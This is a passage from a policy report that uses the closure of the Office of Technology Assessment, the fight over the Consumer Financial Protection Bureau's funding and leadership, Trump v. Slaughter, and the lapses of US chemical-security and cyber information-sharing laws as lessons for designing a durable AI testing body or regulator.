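Supporters of the closure mainly argued that OTA duplicated the work of other organisations. Ron Packard, who was in charge of the spending bill in the House, conceded that OTA had "done a good job" but said that the Congressional Research Service and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) could do the same work. Senator Daniel Inouye answered that GAO employed auditors and accountants, not scientists, and that both agencies also faced cuts. Others suggested the National Academies, the country's main scientific societies, as a replacement. But the academies usually try to agree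 on a recommendation, and many members of Congress wanted a neutral account of their options.

Critics also complained that OTA was slow. Its studies often took 18 months or more, and Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House Science Committee, said that too many arrived after Congress had decided. Defenders pointed out that staff also gave briefings, testified and wrote shorter papers while a study was under way. The complaint was fair, but moving the work to the National Academies would not have fixed the delays, because their studies also took about 18 months on average, after six to nine months of arranging a contract.

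The accusation of bias came mostly from conservatives, and much of it concerned a 1984 background paper on President Reagan's plan for a missile shield. The paper, written for OTA by Ashton Carter, later a secretary of defence, doubted that the technology would work as promised. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused some OTA staff of trying to discredit the plan, in a report that also praised the office's quality controls. Three outside reviewers commended Carter's paper, but Heritage considered them unsympathetic to missile defence. Representative Rush Holt, a physicist, later argued that OTA had simply reported a technical conclusion that the plan's supporters disliked.

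Other evidence suggests that the office was widely trusted. In a 1990 survey of congressional staff, half called OTA "very" useful and none called it "not useful", The New Republic reports. A 1993 study by the American Enterprise Institute and the Brookings Institution, think tanks on the right and the centre-left, found that members of both parties considered it highly credible. But people who find a service useful may not fight to keep it. Critics said that OTA mainly served its own board, and most members of Congress had no right to request a study. Its defenders, including Republicans such as Houghton and Henry Hyde, offered to cut its budget by a third and still lost.

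### A new unit inside the auditor

The other organisations were slow to fill the gap left by OTA. Congress asked the National Academies for 59 reports in 1997 and 1998, compared with about 22 in a typical two-year Congress, but requests were back to normal by 2001–02, for unclear reasons. In 1999 the Congressional Research Service (CRS) spread most of its science analysts among other teams. Its managers thought this improved its work, but Peter Blair, who wrote a book on OTA, thought it weakened CRS's coverage of science policy.

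GAO's work on technology assessment began with a pilot project in 2001, when congressional negotiators told it to spend up to $500,000 on one study. The resulting report covered the use of fingerprints and other biometrics at the border. Congress gave GAO $2.5 million for such work in fiscal 2008. That year a Senate committee decided against a separate office because of budget constraints, although Democrats, who have led most of the attempts to revive OTA, controlled both chambers.

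GAO published 16 technology assessments between 2002 and April 2020, but none between April 2005 and July 2010. In 2019, after Congress asked for a more prominent unit, GAO set up a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team with 49 staff and plans for as many as 140. The team also audits federal science programmes, so its size can't be compared directly with OTA's.

As of 2020, Congress had not given GAO specific statutory authority for these assessments. GAO's instructions came from the reports that accompany spending bills, much as the US centre's $10 million does. GAO was still able to build up the work over two decades, while OTA had a detailed statute but no staff. A unit inside GAO also benefits from belonging to an agency whose audits Congress would miss immediately if they stopped.

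Cuts to GAO can still affect the unit. The agency escaped a proposed 40 per cent cut for fiscal 2026, but almost 200 employees left, according to FedScoop's *GAO’s IT division has been ‘hard hit’ by departures*. It requested $860 million for 2027, nearly 6 per cent more, but would still have about 10 per cent fewer staff than at the end of fiscal 2024. MeriTalk's *GAO Pledges Fraud Battle, Tech Advances With Higher 2027 Budget* lists emerging science and technology among the agency's five priorities. *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts* (Heller, 2026) reports that a spending bill in November included an increase of about the size GAO wanted.

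### Thirty years of attempts to reopen the office

| Year | Proposal | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 and 2003 | House bills with 87 and 65 co-sponsors | $20 million a year authorised | Neither left committee |
| 2007 | Part of a Senate energy bill | $25 million a year authorised | Did not leave committee |
| 2011 to 2018 | Five amendments to House spending bills | $2.5 million in each of the first four | House rejected all five, in 2016 by 223 votes to 179 |
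| 2019 | House spending bill for fiscal 2020 | $6 million | Passed the House, but the final law left it out |
| 2026 | H.R. 10946 | None specified | Introduced on 29 October |

The bills of 2001, 2003 and 2007 would have authorised appropriations but not provided any money. The floor amendments would have provided money, but most took it from other congressional accounts, such as the Architect of the Capitol's building budget, which made the choice harder for members.

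Congress had asked the National Academy of Public Administration, an independent body, to study its need for scientific advice. In its 2019 report, the academy did not evaluate reviving OTA because it thought Congress had already chosen GAO for the task. Michael McCord, a member of the academy's study panel, told a hearing that after 25 years of refusals, he doubted Congress would keep supporting a revived office.

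The latest bill would rename the office the Congressional Office of Technology. Its lead sponsor is Mark Takano, a Democrat, and its co-sponsors include Jay Obernolte, the Republican behind H.R. 9363. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Revive Congressional Technology Office*, the bill responds to the old complaints in several ways. Any member could ask for technical help without the board's approval and would get a reply within 14 days. The board would have to balance formal assessments between the parties' requests as far as practicable, and publish an annual count.

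The bill specifies no funding, although the most recent request is for $6 million, according to FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway*. If Congress passed the bill without an appropriation, the office would have a modern statute but still no employees. The bill will lapse on 3 January unless it becomes law first.

The next Congress may be more receptive to reviving the OTA, since Democrats will control both chambers and AI was a prominent issue in the election. But Congress may focus on creating a special committee on AI instead. Lau and colleagues report that some Democrats want one, while incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdiction. A revived OTA should threaten them less, because it would advise the existing committees and could not write bills.

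### What the old statute can still do

The law authorising the office is still in force, so Congress could probably reopen it with an appropriation alone, without the difficult step of passing a new authorising law. PolicyRisk's *Technology Assessment Board*, a guide to federal law updated in September 2026, still sets out how to appoint the board. The surviving law would also make it harder for opponents to object on the House floor that the spending was unauthorised. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress might also state its intention clearly, because the 1995 law refers to the office's "abolition".

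In 2009, Congress revived another body that had lost its funding in 1995, the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on their procedures. The Conference restarted with $1.5 million and still received only $3.1 million in fiscal 2019, so it had much less to rebuild than OTA would.

The statute could not keep OTA's staff together. An analyst who was 35 when the office closed would be about 66 now. To reopen the office, Congress would have to appoint a new board, which would choose a director, who would have to find offices, hire analysts and earn outside experts' trust. OTA's 750 publications would help new staff understand its methods, but not how experienced project leaders handled disagreements among scientists, companies and politicians. GAO has not fully preserved those methods either. Its first assessment followed its normal audit procedures, and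 the American Action Forum, a think tank, observed in 2018 that GAO's reports offered fewer policy options than OTA's.

The $6 million that the House proposed for OTA in 2019 would have paid for a much smaller office than the one OTA had in 1995. It was about 18 per cent of OTA's 1995 budget, which was worth $33.4 million in 2019 prices. At the same cost per person, it would have paid for about 26 staff instead of 143. The House described the money as initial funding, but the office would have had to win more each year while it was still too small to prove its value.

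The old statute may even hold back reform. Reopening the office under the 1972 rules would be quickest, but those rules still prevent ordinary members of Congress from starting a study. If Congress tried to change the rules first, opponents would have another bill to delay or amend.

### Who would notice if a testing body closed

When OTA closed, committee chairs lost a trusted adviser, but they could still hold hearings and vote. No official lost the power to make a decision, and no company had to stop selling a product. The harm was gradual and hard to trace to the closure. For example, at a hearing after the 2001 anthrax letters, lawmakers relied on a 1993 OTA report. It was still useful, but the office no longer existed to update it.

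When legislators lose an independent source of advice, people with an interest in the outcome offer their own. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* reports that company-sponsored briefings now fill much of that gap for AI. OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $6 million on lobbying in 2025, the same amount the House wanted to spend on reopening OTA. A legislator who gets a clear, free briefing from a company may not realise what an independent adviser would have added.

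An AI testing body that cannot block a model's release therefore needs users who would quickly miss its work. The US centre already has one such user, the General Services Administration, which it helps to evaluate AI tools for federal agencies. Developers may value its warnings about weaknesses in their models, but they can hire private testers and may not want a government body looking for faults. Members of Congress decide its budget but would probably miss it least, because they rarely use its test results directly.

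The Commerce Department would become such a user if a law required it to obtain the centre's assessment before restricting a model. If Congress stopped the centre's funding, the department could not restrict a model until Congress changed the law or someone else did the assessment. This requirement would protect the centre more than a general duty to study AI would, but it would also make the centre more enemies. OTA's paper on missile defence angered senators for years even though nobody had to follow it, and companies would have more reason to attack an assessment that could affect their sales.

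## The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau: funding outside annual appropriations

The Office of Technology Assessment closed because Congress stopped funding it. When Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in 2010, it tried to prevent this by keeping the bureau's money out of the annual spending bills. The CFPB writes and enforces rules for companies that offer mortgages, credit cards and other financial products to the public. Its supporters chose this arrangement because they expected lenders to lobby against the bureau every year.

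### The design of 2010

The Dodd-Frank Act, Congress's main response to the 2008 financial crisis, established the bureau permanently. It gave the director a five-year term and let the president dismiss the director only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The bureau's funding comes from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, which earns its own income from bonds.

The director decides how much the bureau reasonably needs, and the Federal Reserve must transfer that amount, up to a cap. The act bases the cap on the Federal Reserve's operating expenses in 2009 and raises it each year in line with an index of what state and local governments pay their employees:

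cap = percentage × operating expenses in 2009 × later growth in the index

The 2009 expenses were about $4.98 billion, and the percentage was 12 from fiscal 2013, so the cap that year was about $598 million. By fiscal 2025, indexing had raised the cap to about $823 million. The bureau can keep what it does not spend, and the act bars the appropriations committees from reviewing the transfers. However, the act sets no minimum, so a director can request less than the cap or nothing at all.

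### The director, the money and the cap

The director's protection from dismissal was the first to fall. Seila Law, a California law firm that offered help with debt, refused to give the bureau documents and argued that the bureau's structure was unconstitutional. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that Congress could not shield a single director with such wide powers from dismissal. The Court thought the bureau's independent funding made the problem worse because it deprived the president of another way to influence the bureau. It struck down only the dismissal clause, so the bureau kept its powers and funding.

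Directors have since changed with the presidency. Trump's appointee resigned at Joe Biden's request on Biden's first day in office in 2021, and Trump dismissed Biden's appointee, Rohit Chopra, on 1 February 2025.

In 2024 the Supreme Court upheld the bureau's funding by seven votes to two. A trade association for payday lenders had argued that the funding broke the constitutional rule that public money may leave the Treasury only through appropriations made by law. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that an appropriation only has to identify a source of public money and the purposes it may serve, and need not be annual. Congress could therefore fund an AI regulator in a similar way.

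But Congress can amend such a law. The Republicans' tax and spending act of 4 July 2025 lowered the percentage from 12 to 6.5 (Orrick, *GAO issues report on status of CFPB's reorganization efforts*). At fiscal 2025 values, that reduces the cap from about $823 million to about $446 million.

Republicans used reconciliation, a procedure for budget measures that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. A committee had first proposed a cap of zero, but the Senate's adviser on procedure found that this broke the rules for reconciliation. Abolishing the bureau would have needed an ordinary bill and, in practice, 60 Senate votes. If opponents of an AI regulator with the same kind of funding held the presidency and both chambers, they could likewise cut its budget much more easily than they could repeal its statute.

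### Attempts to close the bureau from inside

On 7 February 2025 Trump made Russell Vought, his budget director, also the acting director of the bureau. Within days Vought ordered staff to stop nearly all their work. He also told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter, because it already held more than $700 million. The bureau dismissed 117 probationary employees, and a court order later reinstated them, according to Fox Rothschild's *The GAO Report on the CFPB Reorganization*.

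The employees' union sued, and in March 2025 Judge Amy Berman Jackson in Washington issued a preliminary injunction, which stops a party from acting while a case continues. An appeals panel then let the bureau lay off employees it had individually judged unnecessary for its legal duties. Days later the bureau sent layoff notices to more than 1,500 people, about 88 per cent of its staff, which would have left about 200 (Washington Examiner, *Consumer watchdog agency begins sweeping layoffs and changes in operations*). Jackson suspended the layoffs because she doubted that the bureau had met the panel's condition. The panel overruled her in August, but the full appeals court set that decision aside in December and reheard the case in February 2026.

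The bureau's leaders then prepared a smaller round of layoffs, to begin if the courts lifted the injunction. Berry (2026), in *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts*, reported in June that the appeals court had upheld Jackson's injunction. Law360's *DC Circ. Sends CFPB Layoff Fight Back To District Court* describes a narrower decision, in which the court sent the new plan to Jackson for review instead of approving it immediately. Under either account, the layoffs could not start. On 1 December, GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* still described the plan as subject to litigation.

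In November 2025 the administration also tried to stop the bureau's funding by reinterpreting the statute. Under Dodd-Frank, the money comes from the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings". The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that "earnings" meant what was left after interest costs. The Federal Reserve was then paying more interest than it received, so on this reading it had nothing to transfer, and Vought stopped requesting funds from it.

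Three federal judges rejected that reading, according to National Law Review's *Third District Court Rejects OLC's Interpretation of CFPB Funding Statute*. Jackson did so in December 2025, Edward Davila in California in March 2026 and Ann Aiken in Oregon on 25 September. Aiken took "earnings" to mean revenue before expenses. She pointed out that the Office of Legal Counsel had deducted the Federal Reserve's interest expenses but not its other expenses, and that the office's reading would make the bureau's budget rise and fall with interest rates.

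More than 20 states brought the Oregon case. Aiken also found a breach of the constitutional separation of powers, making hers the first ruling on constitutional grounds in this dispute, according to Legal 500's *Court Vacates CFPB Director's Bid To Zero Out Funds* (2026). By then the bureau had suspended its refusal to ask for money (Hill, *Ore. Judge Rejects CFPB Funding Cutoff Theory*, 2026). All three decisions come from trial courts, so a higher court could still reverse them.

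Aiken held that the acting director has a duty to request what the bureau needs. But the director still decides how much that is, so a director who wants the bureau to do less can conclude that it needs little money. If Congress used this design for an AI regulator, it could set a minimum transfer as well as a maximum.

Vought ran the bureau for almost 18 months without a Senate vote on his appointment to the post. *CFPB gets another acting director as OMB's Vought exits* (Berry, 2026) reports that his term ended on 1 August 2026 and that Mark Paoletta, the bureau's chief legal officer, took over. In June, Trump had nominated Brian Johnson, a former deputy director, as permanent head.

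### Fewer staff, examinations and cases

GAO compared the bureau's recent work with its earlier record. *Why the financial industry is running roughshod over American consumers*, from the critical newsletter Popular Information, quotes the full staff figures from GAO's report. American Banker's *CFPB blocks GAO investigators in layoff report* gives the number of enforcement cases. Money Talks News' *Trump's CFPB Closed 86% of Its Open Supervisory Actions* takes the number of examinations from the bureau's own report to Congress for the year to June 2026.

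| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 1,748 in January 2025 | 1,069 in July 2026 |
| New enforcement cases | Between 8 and 56 a year | One since the bureau changed its priorities |
| Enforcement cases already open in January 2025 | 34 | 20 dismissed |
| Open examinations of companies | 80 | 66 closed |

The only new case was against Synapse, a financial technology company that had lost track of between $60 million and $90 million of customers' deposits. Synapse was bankrupt, and a nominal fine of $1 allows the bureau to compensate victims from a fund of past fines, although Popular Information treats the amount as a sign of leniency.

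The bureau resumed examinations in spring 2026. Gillison (2026) reports in *US consumer watchdog examiners adopt lighter touch amid pressure and threats* that more than half of them went through an "expedited review", meaning that supervisors found minor lapses at most. His sources said such reviews had been rare before.

The bureau also ended 16 final orders in the year to June 2026, according to National Law Review's *CFPB's Latest Semiannual Report Highlights a Dramatic Shift*. In most cases, the companies had already paid the refunds and penalties they owed. But Popular Information reports that Navy Federal Credit Union had paid a $15 million fine and none of the $80.2 million in refunds it owed when the bureau released it from its order in July 2025.

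These figures measure activity, not how much consumers lost. The bureau's leaders describe the reduction as a deliberate policy to ease the burden on companies and respect the limits of the law. GAO could not fully assess the effects, partly because the bureau did not answer its questions about trends in supervision. Complaints have risen steeply, but they are a poor measure of harm because many come through credit repair firms, and the bureau considers some of them duplicate or fraudulent.

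The lower cap explains only part of the planned cut in staff. The CFPB's layoff plan cites both the cap and "Bureau leadership's discretionary priorities". It would keep 50 people in enforcement, compared with 137 in 2026 and 254 in the 2025 budget. The plan would leave 556 employees in total, although the new cap could pay for about 950. That estimate assumes that the bureau spent its whole old cap on its 1,748 employees and other costs, and that spending per person stays the same.

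### What the design delayed and what it prevented

The design has so far prevented the bureau's closure. In 2025 the bureau's opponents controlled the presidency and Congress, but it still has its statutory powers and a source of money. A later director could reopen examinations and bring new cases without a new law from Congress.

The injunction has delayed mass layoffs since April 2025, and the second plan would keep more than twice as many people as the first. But 679 employees have retired or resigned, which accounts for 57 per cent of the planned reduction from 1,748 to 556. A court order against dismissals cannot make specialists stay at an agency whose leaders want to close it. An AI regulator would probably lose people faster, because AI companies could offer them much more money.

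The funding formula likewise delayed a large budget cut for fifteen years. Republicans wanted to reduce the bureau's budget for much of that time, and under annual appropriations they could have done so in any year they had the votes.

Neither the statute nor the funding kept the enforcement work going. An agency usually has wide discretion over which companies to examine and which cases to pursue, so courts rarely order it to bring a particular case. Some of the losses are permanent. The bureau dropped its case over fraud on the payment service Zelle "with prejudice", which prevents it from suing over the same claims again. A new AI regulator could also lose evidence permanently if a developer replaces a model before a later director tries to examine it.

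The lawsuits depended on plaintiffs whom the cuts harmed directly. The union's members faced losing their jobs, and the states used the bureau's complaint data in their own investigations. If a testing body had 30 staff and no state or company relied on its work, few plaintiffs might be willing or able to sue over cuts to it. Dodd-Frank also gave the bureau specific duties that courts could enforce, such as running a consumer complaints unit. H.R. 9363 would permit but not require the US centre's director to publish evaluations, so a court could hardly order their publication.

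The bureau's leaders used the same gap in 2026, when they stopped publishing the written accounts in consumer complaints. They regarded publication as discretionary. *CFPB dodges GAO questions about data reliability, complaint database* (Bracken, 2026) reports that they called the accounts misleading and of minimal benefit, while consumer groups accused them of hiding companies' misconduct.

States have taken over some of the bureau's work. Dodd-Frank bans unfair and abusive practices and lets states enforce that ban against many lenders. Money Talks News reports that state attorneys general and banking agencies have increased their enforcement and hired former bureau staff. The Great American AI Act's block on state laws would remove much of this kind of backup for AI regulation.

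### Protection from pressure or escape from control

Supporters of independent funding argue that a regulator must be able to act against companies with money and allies in Congress. Under annual appropriations, a company under investigation can ask a friendly legislator to cut the regulator's budget or forbid spending on a particular rule. Other federal banking regulators are also funded outside annual appropriations, some by industry fees. The bureau returned more than $21 billion to consumers in its first 14 years, according to the Oregon Attorney General's *AG Wins Court Order Keeping the Consumer Bureau Funded* (2026), a press release from the winning side in the funding case. That figure does not show how much the bureau would have recovered under annual appropriations.

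Opponents argue that elected representatives should decide each year whether an agency deserves its money. The bureau sends Congress no budget justification (CFPB, 2026). Justice Samuel Alito argued in his 2024 dissent that the majority's reasoning would let Congress give the executive a source of money indefinitely and lose control of how much the executive spends. Legislators who give up the annual vote also constrain their successors, who may have to pass a new law, perhaps over a veto, to get it back.

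The bureau's current leaders make a related complaint. In a report on lending discrimination, they claimed that earlier administrations had "weaponized" the bureau and exceeded its mandate, according to National Law Review's *CFPB Spent 2025 Reversing Fair Lending Efforts, Bureau Said in Annual Report*. The evidence on enforcement does not support the broadest version of this claim. An inspector general's report in late 2026, requested by a Republican subcommittee chairman, found that the bureau under Chopra had followed the applicable procedures, according to House Financial Services Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Maxine Waters Leads First Democratic Hearing Since November's Landslide Victory* (2026). Bracken adds that the report found monthly enforcement at or below earlier levels. A regulator can follow its procedures and still interpret its powers too broadly, so the report does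 not settle whether particular rules went too far.

Congress kept other ways to supervise the bureau, including regular reports and audits. By April 2026, GAO, the inspector general and outside auditors had made 518 recommendations, and the bureau had resolved 91 per cent of them. But auditors can only make recommendations, and the bureau declined to meet GAO for its first review of the 2025 cuts and did not answer some questions in the second. If the bureau had depended on an annual appropriation, the appropriations committees could have withheld money until it answered.

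The objection about democratic control has therefore become a problem for the bureau's supporters too. Congress designed the funding for a director independent of both Congress and the president. Since 2020 the president has been able to dismiss the director at will, so the funding now protects the president's appointee from Congress. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but they cannot restore the bureau's work simply by voting it more money, because the director decides how much to request and how to spend it.

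A budget fixed for several years might answer more of the objection than the 2010 formula does. Congress could, for example, set a minimum and a maximum for five years and require the regulator to justify its spending in public before the next period. Legislators would decide the budget at regular intervals, and the regulator would not have to defend its whole budget during every investigation. Opponents could still cut the budget at the end of each period.

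### Trump v. Slaughter and an independent AI regulator

The 2020 ruling concerned agencies with a single director. It left open whether Congress could protect a regulator by putting several commissioners in charge, as it had done with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. The FTC has five commissioners with seven-year terms, and the law let a president dismiss them only on the three grounds that Dodd-Frank set for the bureau's director. In March 2025 Trump dismissed two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without citing any of those grounds. He told them their service did not fit his administration's priorities.

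On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled for Trump, six to three, in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who answers to the voters for how officials use it and must therefore be able to dismiss those officials at will. Roberts treated the FTC's powers to make binding rules, investigate companies, decide cases and sue in court as executive power.

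The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), which had upheld the commissioners' protection from removal. Courts at first applied that precedent broadly to other multimember boards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Slaughter argued that Congress had relied on the precedent when designing agencies. Roberts replied that the design was flawed because it insulated agencies from the president, which often just made them more subservient to Congress.

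This decision would almost certainly apply to a federal AI commission that could make rules, demand documents or fine developers. Congress could still require Senate confirmation of its members and give them fixed terms, but a president could dismiss them at any time. The same would apply to the under secretary in the FRONTIER Act, who would regulate developers.

The law is less clear for a body that only tests models. The Court accepted that some offices may hold no executive power, and H.R. 9363 would give the US centre no authority to make or enforce rules. In 2020 the Court had also recognised an exception for lower-ranking officers with limited duties and no policymaking role. Congress could try to use either point to defend a clause protecting the centre's director from dismissal. But the director would work inside the Commerce Department and advise the executive on national security,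 and the 2026 opinion describes the president's power over subordinates very broadly. Such a clause might have kept Collin Burns in the post in April 2026, but it would now face a serious challenge in court.

The Federal Reserve may remain an exception because of its historical link to the country's first national banks, a link an AI regulator would not have. In a separate, narrow ruling, the Court found that the administration had not let a Federal Reserve governor argue her case before Trump dismissed her, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*.

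The decision may also affect technical staff. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told the ABA Journal that the Court cited no exception for the rules protecting federal employees from arbitrary dismissal, although other precedents still support them. If courts later weakened those rules, an AI regulator would lose one of the few advantages it can offer specialists over a company job.

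Congress could instead put a testing body under its own control by placing it in the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Only Congress can remove the head of GAO, who serves a single 15-year term. But in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot give executive power to an official it can remove. The testing body could examine models and publish its findings without the president's permission, but Congress would have to leave issuing orders and imposing fines to an agency under the president's control.

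## Two US security laws that expired

The CFPB lost staff and money, but it kept its legal powers because the law behind them has no end date. Congress did put end dates on two security laws, and both expired when it did not renew them in time. The first let the government inspect chemical plants that terrorists might attack or steal from, and Congress never revived it. The second protects companies that share information about cyberattacks, and Congress has passed three short extensions of it since 2025.

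### Chemical security on short renewals

Congress authorised the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards in a 2006 spending law, and the programme started in 2007. Sites that held more than a set quantity of certain chemicals, such as chlorine, had to report them to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the part of DHS that later ran the programme, decided which sites were high-risk. Those sites had to write security plans, admit inspectors and have people with access to dangerous areas checked against the government's terrorist watchlist. In 2023 about 3,200 of the country's roughly 45,000 chemical facilities were high-risk, according to GAO's September 2026 report *Chemical Security*.

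The first authority was due to expire in 2009. The Congressional Research Service (2009) reported that the Obama administration and some members of Congress wanted to extend the existing rules, while others wanted to revise them and write more of them into law. Congress kept extending the programme for short periods. By 2014, DHS officials were asking for multi-year authority so that the government and companies could plan, Claims Journal (2014) reported. DHS had still not inspected 3,972 sites.

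That December Congress gave the programme its own act, valid for four years. ACD's *Government Affairs*, a page from the chemical distributors' trade association, lists the extensions that followed. Congress extended the programme for 15 months in January 2019, for about four months in March 2020 as part of a pandemic relief law, and for three years in July 2020, one day before it would have expired.

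### How one senator stopped the renewal

In 2023 Gary Peters, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Homeland Security Committee, wanted to renew the programme for five years. Dow, BASF and the main chemical trade associations supported him. The House instead passed a two-year extension by 409 votes to 1 on 25 July, two days before the programme was due to expire.

With so little time left, Peters asked the Senate on 26 July to pass the House bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that passes a bill at once unless a senator objects. Rand Paul, the committee's senior Republican, objected. Paul (2023) complained that the committee had held no hearing on whether the programme worked. According to ICIS's *Senator's opposition ends US chem plant security programme* (2023), he also cited a 2021 GAO report that found at least 16 per cent of the sites overlapped with other programmes. He guessed that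 companies would keep their fences and barbed wire anyway, to protect their investment.

Paul offered to let the programme continue if the Senate attached his Duplication Scoring Act, which would make GAO check new bills for overlap with existing programmes. Peters (2023) replied that several committees had concerns about that act, and that national security should not depend on a "completely unrelated bill". The Senate could still have used its slower, ordinary procedure, but it left for its August recess and the programme expired.

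*CFATS and Congress* (2023), from the specialist blog Chemical Facility Security News, said Paul had a good point about hearings, since there had been none in that Congress or the previous one, but that he could have asked for one himself. It also pointed out a problem with the programme's new end date. The House bill originally extended the programme to 30 September 2025, the end of a fiscal year, so Congress could have added later extensions to a stopgap spending law. A House committee changed the date to 27 July 2025. Like the programme's existing July deadline, this fell when Congress had no urgent spending law to attach a renewal to.

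### Inspections and checks that stopped

On 28 July 2023 the agency lost its power to demand reports, inspect sites and enforce their security plans. It had been inspecting about 160 sites and checking about 9,000 names a month, according to *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* (Murray, 2023), an article by the agency's head of chemical security. A year later, *State of Chemical Security* (Murray, 2024) estimated that the agency had missed 1,650 inspections and 100,000 name checks.

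In the past, 35 per cent of inspections found at least one problem that the site had to fix, such as an unmonitored alarm system. Murray applied that rate to the 1,650 missed inspections and concluded that about 577 sites might have an undiscovered weakness. This projection assumes that each missed inspection would have been at a different site.

The name checks are easier to assess. The programme vetted about 500,000 people and found 13 on the watchlist, or roughly one in 38,000. If companies had kept submitting 9,000 names a month, the agency would have checked another 360,000 people by late November 2026 and, at that rate, found about nine more. Being on the watchlist does not prove that someone plans an attack. But the checks cost only about $500,000 a year, and companies can't run them themselves because only the government has the list.

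Nobody has measured whether the sites became less secure. Agency officials told GAO in June 2026 that they had not assessed this. Brenntag, a large chemical distributor, said it would keep its existing security plans but worried about companies under more financial pressure, according to FOX 4 News' *US government eager to renew powers*. Murray's 2024 presentation lists cuts in security staff among the effects on industry but gives no figures. Paul's prediction that companies would protect themselves is also untested because inspections stopped.

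Some disruption to business is better documented. Six months after the expiry, some fertiliser companies could not work with new distributors because they could not complete the required security clearance, according to ICIS's *No end in sight for lapse of US chemical anti-terrorism program* (2024). Murray wrote that the programme's continuity had let companies forecast their security budgets years ahead. The agency also stopped preparing stricter physical and cybersecurity standards.

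### Staff without powers

The agency kept its inspectors at first, and moved staff to ChemLock, a voluntary programme that advises companies on chemical security. At the end of September 2024, 14 months after the expiry, 214 people still worked on chemical security, filling 96 per cent of the authorised posts. The agency still had the money to pay inspectors, but they could only visit sites that invited them.

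A year later, 52 of those people remained, not counting staff on leave who were about to go. GAO links the fall to the 2025 personnel cuts, which also affected many other agencies, so the expiry did not directly cause it. But the expiry probably made these posts easier to cut, because the staff no longer had inspections to carry out. The administration also wanted to end ChemLock, and Chemical Facility Security News (2026) attributed this to ChemLock's association with the old programme.

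GAO reported that ChemLock still existed in September 2026, but that the agency had stopped most of its site assessments. Officials could not collect the information needed to identify high-risk sites. They no longer kept the old inspection data in a form that GAO could use, and their last documented assessment of risks to the chemical industry dated from 2015. Under the old two-year inspection cycle, every high-risk site would have been inspected at least once since the programme ended.

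GAO recommended that the agency find a way to offer voluntary name checks. DHS refused in August 2026, citing legal and privacy concerns and the resources the checks would need. If Congress restored the programme now, the agency would have to identify the high-risk sites again and rebuild most of its specialist staff before inspections could return to their old level.

Companies also told GAO that they trusted the agency less after the staff cuts. Their former contacts had known the sites well, and companies had been able to discuss weaknesses with them without fear of punishment. The agency had enforcement powers for most of that time, so this is some evidence that companies will speak openly to a body that can punish them. Familiar, experienced staff may matter as much as the absence of penalties. However, GAO spoke to only six companies and three trade associations, so their experience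 may not be typical.

### A law that protects companies when they share

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, by contrast, protects companies from lawsuits if they share details of cyberattacks and defences with the government or each other, but does not require them to do anything. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (Brown, 2026) lists further protections, including an exemption from antitrust law, confidential treatment of commercial information and priority over conflicting state laws.

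A bank that finds signs of an intruder may want to warn other banks within minutes. Without the law, its lawyers might want to review each message first, in case a customer sues over personal data or a regulator treats cooperation between competitors as collusion. The law lets them approve an automatic system once instead. But banks that build such systems, and companies that sign long-term sharing agreements, need the protection to last for years.

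Congress originally gave the law a ten-year term. Since that term ended, it has extended the law only alongside government funding.

| Date | What happened | New end date |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Congress passed the law | 30 September 2025 |
| 30 September 2025 | The law expired, just before a government shutdown | None |
| 12 November 2025 | The law that ended the shutdown revived it | 30 January 2026 |
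| 30 January 2026 | It expired again | None |
| 3 February 2026 | A spending law revived it | 30 September 2026 |
| 2 September 2026 | A stopgap spending law extended it before it expired | 11 December 2026 |

The first gap lasted about six weeks and the second a few days. The first extension protected companies for about eleven weeks, the second for about eight months and the third for about ten weeks. The September stopgap passed the Senate by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48. An earlier House version would have ended a week sooner, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Passes Stopgap Funding Bill Extending Key Tech Programs* (2026).

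Brown describes the February renewal as retroactive to 30 September 2025, so it could help a company that had kept sharing during the gaps. But the company could not have known at the time that Congress would protect it, and a cautious lawyer would have advised it to wait. Retroactive renewal would have helped even less with chemical security, because missed inspections cannot be carried out retroactively.

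### Whether companies shared less

There is little evidence that companies shared much less during the first gap. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) reports that the effect on sharing "appears to have been limited", but gives no figures. Any fall would be hard to attribute to the law's expiry, because the government shutdown disrupted the agencies that receive the information.

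Companies may have kept sharing because they expected Congress to revive the law soon, or because their existing contracts covered the sharing. The 2015 law also continues to protect information shared before it expired. A permanent expiry could have a larger effect than a six-week gap.

The warnings from business groups are predictions. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that several associations wrote to House leaders in July 2026 about Gold Eagle, a new Treasury Department clearinghouse that helps companies and agencies find and fix software vulnerabilities. The associations said the administration had made clear that Gold Eagle depended on the law's protections. This is plausible, since companies would have to disclose vulnerabilities to take part. But the groups wanted the law renewed, and they did not show how much less companies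 would share without it.

### The ten-year extension in the defence bill

Section 1706 of the House's annual defence bill, H.R. 8800, would extend the law through 2035. Riley reports in *National security depends on reauthorized cyber-threat sharing law* that the House passed the bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July 2026. In a letter dated 1 November, 35 business associations urged the leaders of the armed services committees to keep the section in the final bill.

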